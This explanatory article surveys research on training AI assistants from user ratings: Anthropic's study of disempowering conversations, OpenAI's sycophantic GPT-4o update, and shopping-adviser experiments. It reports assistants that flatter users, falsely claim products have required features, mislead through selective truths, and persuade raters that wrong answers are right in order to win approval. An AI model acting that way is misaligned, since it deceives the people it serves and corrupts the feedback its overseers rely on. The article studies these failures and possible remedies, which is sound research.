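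One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grade of "mild" counts as agreeing with a grade of "moderate", and the analysis of ratings depends on the line between mild and moderate.

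Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up, which is the baseline in the table.

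| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Value judgements | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |
| Actions | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |

Users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with the potential for each kind of distortion. The pattern was the same in every subject area, so it doesn't arise only because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

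The result mainly concerns moderate cases. In the December sample, moderate potential was about five times as common as severe potential for beliefs, ten times for value judgements and over fifty times for actions. So a typical flagged conversation about actions would involve someone who left a few significant decisions to the assistant, and very few would involve someone who left most of their life decisions to it.

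Timing could also explain some of the difference. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 74% of rated interactions in the last three months of 2024 and to nearly 84% in October 2025. Flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025, so a disproportionate share of them come from months when ratings were higher overall. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate almost one percentage point above the baseline. The researchers describe checking the difference by subject area but not by month.

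They name other limits themselves. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply pleased the user. People choose whether to rate, and they may do so mostly when a conversation went very well or very badly. Users also didn't see alternative answers, so a person who gave a thumbs-up to a reply that took their side might have liked a more balanced one just as much. Only experiments that vary the assistant's answers, like those on sycophancy, can test that.

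Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether a subject became more popular in months when more of its conversations were flagged. Across about 14 months, the correlation was .92 for mental health and −.92 for software development. These figures are weak evidence about what users want, because any two quantities that rise steadily over a year will be strongly correlated, and people were talking to Claude more about personal matters, possibly for reasons unrelated to distortion.

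Even if users prefer such conversations, they may have good reasons. The researchers accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who is exhausted and asks to be told what to do first may want just that, and may be better off for it. The study didn't measure whether the advice was good, so it can't distinguish these users from those the assistant misled.

### Ratings after a user had acted

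In a few conversations, users wrote something that suggested the distortion had actually happened. In the December sample, about 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs of distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs of distorted actions. Some users had sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me".

Anthropic says that users view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably in the moment, but tend to rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on them. This resembles the difference between immediate and hindsight ratings. However, the researchers identified these cases of distorted action partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret following advice will seldom give it a thumbs-up. Someone who followed the advice and was pleased with the result wouldn't count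 as a case, and neither would someone who regretted it but never returned to the chat. The low ratings therefore don't show how often people who act on such advice come to regret it.

The same caution applies to the high ratings for distorted beliefs, because the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users almost by definition. The figure for value judgements may also rest on few cases, because the researchers found none in the December sample.

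Still, the contrast suggests that waiting until people have acted before asking for a rating would catch only the mistakes they can recognise as mistakes. A person whose former partner blocks them after a scripted message learns that something went wrong. But someone who cancels subscriptions or ends friendships because of a conspiracy belief may see nothing that contradicts it, and most users in that position went on believing.

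### A preference model that was nearly indifferent

Developers can train a preference model on broader criteria instead of training an assistant on raw thumbs-ups. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage distortion.

The researchers had a language model generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a distorting answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model classified whether each reply supported the distortion. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which selects the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N makes the selection depend more strongly on the preference model's scores, so the share of distorting replies selected would rise with N if the model tended to score them above other replies, and fall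 if it tended to score them below.

The share hardly changed. The preference model didn't encourage distortion, as training on thumbs-ups might have, but it didn't reliably discourage it either. The honesty and harmlessness criteria may have offset users' liking for such replies, but the experiment didn't test each criterion separately. The conversations were also unlike ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen ones likely to cause trouble.

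In one published example, the two kinds of reply differ only slightly. A parent has turned off the television, and their three-year-old is having a tantrum. The parent asks whether to allow ten more minutes. Both replies tell the parent to keep the television off and suggest words to use, but only the second adds "you know your kid and your situation best". The judging model classified only the first as supporting distortion, and the preference model scored it higher, at 1.25 against 0.56. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the first reply is about 67%.

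The parent would probably do the same thing after either reply, so the preferred reply would do less to encourage them to think for themselves without making their decision any worse. The judging model also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, which makes a small preference in either direction hard to detect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Claude study compares conversations with one another, so it can't show what happens when a company changes its assistant to earn more thumbs-ups. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about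 a day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some reward answers that are correct, safe or in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and others reward answers that users like. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

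Adding a signal can do this even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on predicted thumbs-ups, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the two scores.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs-ups | Advantage of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1.0 |
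| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 |

Training discourages flattery when thumbs-ups have a weight of 0.2 in the reward, but rewards it when the weight is 0.5. These ratings can be useful alongside other reward signals, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but their effect depends on what else the developer rewards and by how much.

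We don't know how much of the April problem the thumbs data caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI describes no test in which it removed only the new signal. A few days before the longer account, OpenAI said more generally in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

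### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good. The company had also run A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and product usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

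The doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the experts' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

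One weakness of this procedure is that it used thumbs-ups in both training and testing the update. If training teaches a model to earn approval by flattery, a test that counts approval will show an improvement. Such a test can still find many other faults. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but the experts were not simply reporting whether they had enjoyed an answer.

Users' reactions also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback after the release and changed its mind within two days. Perhaps the flattery became more obvious with repeated use, or the worst examples only emerged with a much larger group of users. The company hasn't published the ratings from either stage, so we can't tell whether average approval fell or a minority complained loudly. It didn't measure users' decisions either. Favourable ratings led OpenAI to release a version that it soon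 judged to be worse, but it based that judgement on its own view of how the model should behave.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give expert testers more weight and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also said it would change how it used feedback in training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

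### What developers do with ratings now

OpenAI has kept using feedback from users. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain the change in detail. It said it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

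Return visits take longer to collect than thumbs-ups but share some of their weaknesses. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were also more willing to return to the sycophantic assistant. Long-term satisfaction would be more informative if OpenAI asked people about particular decisions after they knew the results, but it hasn't said that it does.

Other measures depend less on what users like. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for long conversations, such as those with people in distress. It also decided that ChatGPT should help people weigh a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it directly. If the Claude ratings are a guide, some users will like this less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* listed "minimizing sycophancy" among the new model's advances.

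Later reporting suggests that user approval remained important inside OpenAI. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that the company's chief executive declared a "code red" that December over competition from Google. His memo called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism. According to passages of the article quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, engineers had trained GPT-4o on such signals, using people's choices between pairs of answers that ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. The model became very popular, so engineers kept using the method in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

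According to the same passages, users increasingly preferred early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices, but these versions showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and a model can become more useful for everyday decisions without getting better at science. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence from a real product on whether satisfaction tracks better answers as a model is trained.

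OpenAI has also tried to let users set the chatbot's tone separately. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Users can now choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. In the experiments on sycophancy, tone seemed to affect mainly ratings. If that also holds in ordinary use, a warmer style could win back approval without making the advice worse, provided that it doesn't also change the chatbot's verdict.

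Anthropic gives less detail about how it uses ratings. Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays "a central role" in training assistants generally, alongside artificial examples that developers generate from written principles. Human feedback includes paid raters' judgements, so this doesn't mean that developers train on thumbs-ups. The researchers warn that training preference models on thumbs-ups could create bad incentives, but they don't say whether Anthropic does so.

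A later Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for guidance examined the model's behaviour instead of users' approval. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic identified the situations where this happened most and created artificial training examples from them. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. This shows that a developer can reduce a fault that users may not complain about, although a less sycophantic answer isn't always better.

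Ratings would still influence models if developers stopped training on them but kept using them to choose what to release. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that A/B tests push models towards keeping users even if nobody intends it. A company that repeatedly tests several versions and releases the one users like best is selecting among models the way best-of-N sampling selects among replies. The essay offers no measurements. A company can limit the effect by rejecting popular versions that fail other tests, but those tests have to check for the right fault, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

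## Training an assistant on immediate satisfaction: the shopping-adviser experiment

OpenAI judged its April 2025 update to GPT-4o by the model's behaviour because it didn't know what users went on to decide. Researchers can know this in a simulated shop because they set the facts about every product. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of shopping adviser. One learned from ratings customers gave before finding out whether their purchase was suitable, and the other from ratings they gave afterwards. The first kind received almost perfect ratings in training while its customers' purchases got worse.

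### What earlier studies found about raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

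They also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a helpful correction 45% of the time. Two kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of several answers, but some kinds rose during Claude 2's training.

Newer evidence suggests that the pull towards agreement depends on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three sets of preference data. In all three, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. When users made moral claims that the researchers' grading model classed as invalid, the gap was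 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, the voting website later renamed LMArena. It was −2.3 points in a dataset whose annotators were recruited from five countries to study differences in values.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs were correct, comparing work produced before and after RLHF. People had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the source of the reward, but barely improved correctness. For reading questions, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70% when the reward came from a preference model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, approval of incorrect ones rose from 30% to 48%.

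These people were trying to be accurate, so the model had become better at convincing them, not merely at pleasing them. However, they were only checking answers and, unlike a customer in a shop, had no decision of their own to make.

### Three televisions and one requirement

In each of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, a customer chooses among three products of one type, such as televisions or dishwashers. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The adviser sees a list of each product's price and eight features, although the list sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask the adviser about everything else.

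The researchers give each decision a utility score:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement.
- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

One of the published conversations involved these televisions. The scores assume that B is not 8K.

| Television | Price | Listed resolution | Score for buying it |
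|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

The customer asked for the cheapest 8K television. The adviser trained on immediate ratings recommended B and said it had 8K resolution, so the customer bought it. A customer who believes they got what they wanted for $428 less than the next suitable model has every reason to give a rating of five out of five, but this purchase scores −1. The adviser trained on later ratings recommended C, which scores 1.

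The score doesn't directly measure decision gain, because every customer in the experiment had an adviser. But zero is a reasonable benchmark, since a customer who can't find out which products are suitable can leave without buying anything, which scores zero. Buying blindly would usually be worse. If a third of products had the required feature, blind purchases would average at most 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. An adviser whose customers average below zero has left them worse off than buying nothing would have.

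### Expected and actual value

Liang and colleagues trained the advisers on the preferences of customers simulated by Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model. Each customer talked to advisers from two shops, decided what to buy in each, and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. The researchers trained on 10,000 of these comparisons for each type of scenario. In the immediate version, the customer compared the shops without knowing how the purchases had turned out. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement.

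The researchers explain the difference with two quantities. The *foresight value* is how good the customer expects the outcome to be after talking to the adviser. In simplified notation, it is

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "television B is 8K", and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. b(s | z) is the probability that the customer then gives to s. U(s, z) is how good the outcome would be if s were true and the customer acted as someone in state of mind z would. The sum covers all possible states of the world.

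The *hindsight value* replaces the customer's probabilities with those of a world model, which is a model that predicts what would actually happen:

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z)

Here w is the information available to the world model, which can exclude everything the adviser said. The adviser still influences what the customer buys, because z remains in U(s, z), but it can no longer influence how good the purchase looks afterwards.

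Suppose none of the televisions is 8K. The adviser can admit this, in which case the customer will buy nothing, or it can falsely say that the cheapest one is 8K. If the customer is 90% sure the claim is true and buys that television, the values are as follows.

| Adviser's answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| False "yes", customer buys | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
| Honest "no", customer leaves | 0 | 0 |

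Training favours the false answer when it uses foresight value and the honest one when it uses hindsight value. A rating given straight after a conversation isn't exactly foresight value, since it may also reflect politeness or speed, but it does depend on the customer's beliefs about the product, which the adviser has just shaped. The incentive to give the false answer arises when the truth is disappointing. If the cheapest television really were 8K, the honest answer would please the customer just as much.

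Asking customers about accuracy does not solve this problem. The rating instructions for the simulated customers reserved the lowest score for "misleading or incorrect information" and the highest for clear and accurate help, but a customer who believed a false answer would still have given it a high score.

### Ratings and purchases during training

During training on immediate feedback, the adviser's ratings rose steadily and its customers' utility fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, ratings and utility rose together. The table gives the final results for Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the two models that the researchers trained as advisers. In one of their two training methods, the adviser kept writing new answers for a preference model to score, and in the other it learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

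| Training | Mean rating (−1 to 1) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| New answers, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| New answers, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Fixed comparisons, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Fixed comparisons, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

On the original five-point scale, 0.97 is about 4.9 and 0.41 is about 3.8. A developer who chose between these advisers by their ratings would have picked the harmful one, which scored more than a point higher. Its average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of its customers bought something unsuitable.

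Immediate feedback did more harm when the adviser kept generating new answers. This fits Goodhart's law, since an adviser that can try new answers has more chances to find ones that please customers without helping them. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to recommend restaurants and online courses.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined how training on immediate satisfaction changed what the shopping adviser told customers. They took 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of each: one where the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, one where it lacked the feature, and one where no information about the feature was listed.

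| Feature of the cheapest product | Adviser said it was present, before training | Adviser said it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three versions were equally common, these figures show how much a customer could learn from a "yes". Before training, 73% of the adviser's positive answers were about products listed as having the feature, compared with only 39% after training.

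The adviser still seemed able to identify the facts. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its beliefs. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between those beliefs and what the adviser told customers.

Some of the most damaging answers contained no false statement, so a developer who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss them. The researchers call this way of misleading people "paltering". For example, an adviser might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. Before training, paltering was associated with utility 0.49 lower than for otherwise similar answers. After training, the gap was 0.89, nearly as large as the gap between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product.

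### Two hundred people in the same shop

Liang and colleagues then tested two advisers based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people recruited online. Each person took part in one of ten scenarios, and half used each adviser. They read a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, received an answer the adviser had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Then they rated the service. Next, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also said whether they would keep or return the product, and the researchers used the returns to measure regret.

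| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two advisers until they learned what they had bought. With 100 people in each group, the gap of 0.05 between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. So real customers did not prefer the harmful adviser, although the simulated customers' ratings might suggest that they would. A developer could not have used the real customers' immediate ratings to tell which adviser was better, even though one left customers worse off than buying nothing and the other helped them.

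In hindsight, buyers did rate the better adviser higher. This is partly a result of the design, because before their second rating, buyers learned the very fact that largely determined their score. In ordinary life, people may learn less about how a decision turned out, or learn it from a less reliable source.

Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with utility among people who used the hindsight-trained adviser (p = .0005), but not among those who used the other adviser (p = .47). The researchers call the first correlation strong. If they calculated it across the 100 people in the group, the p-value implies a correlation of about .34, so ratings and utility shared about 12% of their variation. The second correlation would be about .07, either positive or negative.

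A plausible reason for the contrast is that an honest adviser tells customers different things. Some hear that a cheap product has what they need, and others hear that nothing suits them. The first group is more satisfied and also gets better results. When an adviser says yes to nearly everyone, customers with good and bad purchases have heard much the same thing, so their ratings have little to do with what they bought. How informative ratings are therefore depends partly on the assistant. A developer who finds a positive correlation between ratings and results with one model can't assume that it will hold after further training on those ratings.

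Hindsight feedback can also miss mistakes. In one published scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models were listed as having them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained adviser mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would later have found that the racks were adjustable, but would not have learned from this that another suitable model cost $180 less. The score was 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the mistake was much smaller than buying an unsuitable product.

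If an adviser wrongly talks a customer out of a good purchase, the customer gets no new information. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, in which the simulated customer learned the full facts. This aligned ratings more closely with utility, but a real shop could rarely give its customers all the facts.

### Does the result apply outside the simulated shop?

The shop was a favourable setting for false claims because customers could not look up a specification sheet, ask a friend or consult another shop. Many real shoppers can do these things, and an adviser they caught in a lie would lose their approval. The customers in the experiment were more like people asking about a rash or an unfamiliar tax rule, who may have no easy way to check the answer.

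The advisers were also small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and are now several generations old. A more capable model might give honest answers that customers find more useful, or more convincing false ones. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger. The advisers also learned only from customers' satisfaction, without the other reward signals that companies such as OpenAI use.

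The training used no human ratings. To check the simulated customers, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer every time. This result is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. The simulated customers also gave much higher ratings than real people did (nearly 4.9 versus 3.74), although the two figures come from different models and training methods.

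Meta has run a similar experiment on a real product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users would give the Meta AI chatbot's replies a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers added the model's predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

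| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from users |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Helpfulness scores, based on expert annotators' preferences, fell slightly at the lower weight and more at the higher one. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and over-optimised versions repeatedly ended their replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

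Love reactions and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, so the fall in helpfulness is another example of Goodhart's law. Han and colleagues consider the lower weight a good compromise. They didn't measure users' decisions, and a fall in annotators' scores is much weaker evidence of harm than customers buying the wrong product. But unlike the shopping experiment, theirs used feedback from real users during training.

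### When the simulated outcome is wrong

It would be impractical for developers to wait for thousands of people to buy televisions and report back, and unethical to let people suffer the results of bad advice just to collect ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore propose simulating the outcomes. The simulation depends on the world model, but they argue that the model doesn't need to be very accurate.

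If the simulation wrongly reports an unsuitable purchase as suitable in 30% of cases, a false "yes" in the shop where no television is 8K earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, while an honest "no" still earns 0. In this example, lying would earn more than honesty only if the simulation were wrong more than half of the time. The adviser can't make these errors more common by describing the television more enthusiastically if the simulation doesn't use the conversation as input. If the simulation treated the adviser's claims as true, the original problem would return.

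The researchers tested this by using the adviser's own model, Llama 2 7B, to simulate outcomes in place of the model ten times its size. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from training on immediate feedback.

A shop, however, is easy to simulate because the world model only has to indicate whether a product has a certain feature. To judge advice about leaving a job, it would have to predict how a particular person's career and mood would change. If it consistently overestimated how happy people are after a promotion, every adviser trained with it would learn from that error and be rewarded for recommending ambitious moves. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture such complex situations, and suggest that future versions adapt to the context and to each user's preferences.

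### Outcomes that take years

A developer also has to decide how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues give a bound on what a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of an outcome. It uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less each later step counts than the one before. The possible error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

so it shrinks towards zero as N grows, but does so slowly if the distant future matters. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a rater who sees one year of outcomes could still miss up to 88% of the largest possible difference between two decisions. After ten years, the figure would be about 30%. These are worst cases. A customer learns most of what matters about a television's resolution on the first day, whereas a choice of degree may look good for a year and bad for the next ten.

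Waiting for real outcomes creates another difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes it as a credit-assignment problem. When an outcome arrives long after a conversation, it is hard to tell how much the advice contributed because so much else has happened. The feedback is also sparse, so developers tend to train on whatever they can measure quickly. Han and colleagues similarly found that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its replies.

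Some effects may never appear as the outcome of a single decision. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) is about the gradual loss of skills, relationships and control over one's own choices. Someone who asks an assistant to draft every difficult message might be satisfied with each one, even after learning how the recipient responded, and still become worse at writing them. A hindsight rating for each message would not detect this.

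### Asking the same people again

A simpler remedy is to ask users for a second rating after they have had time to act on the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. Users first rate a chatbot conversation. When the extension detects a later email on a related subject, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it shows them the original exchange and asks whether they would change their rating.

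Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down and 8 went up. Of the 23 accuracy ratings that changed, 20 went down. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another participant, however, read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy.

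The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = .045). The researchers tested five qualities, and if the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be about 23%. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. The study shows that developers can collect delayed ratings in everyday use, but it is weak evidence about how ratings usually change. The researchers did not train a model on the delayed ratings.

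### Learning from corrections and correct answers

Feedback on outcomes can come from sources other than users. In one version of their experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead of for convincing raters. Its answers became more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. For the reading questions, the correct answers came from several people who had worked without a time limit. This method works where someone can establish the right answer, but often no one can do that for advice about a quarrel or a career.

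Software agents that make predictions can also learn from what happened. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day in one set-up, the agent receives a record of its past commitments and how they turned out, including the number of false alarms, and none of this feedback depends on users' opinions.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not by itself remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it.

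Ordinary users can also make a model more accurate when their feedback contains information about its mistakes. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked at over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users retried the same request with some feedback, such as a clarification or correction, while only about 1% of messages expressed praise. The researchers had a model revise its unsatisfactory answers using such feedback, then trained it to prefer the revised versions.

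For mathematics, they used the same method with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Such a comment points to a possible error, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that the user was dissatisfied. But the users were simulated, and their comments pointed to steps that human annotators had already marked as wrong. Real users would miss some errors and object to some correct steps, so this result is closer to evidence that expert feedback helps.

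*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used follow-up messages from real conversations to train a model. The researchers compared what the model would write before and after seeing the user's next message, and trained it towards the second version. The model improved on standard tests of alignment and of following instructions without getting worse at other tasks. A follow-up message can reveal a mistake the user has noticed, such as code that doesn't run. This method would not have helped the customer who bought the wrong television, because they had no complaint until it arrived.
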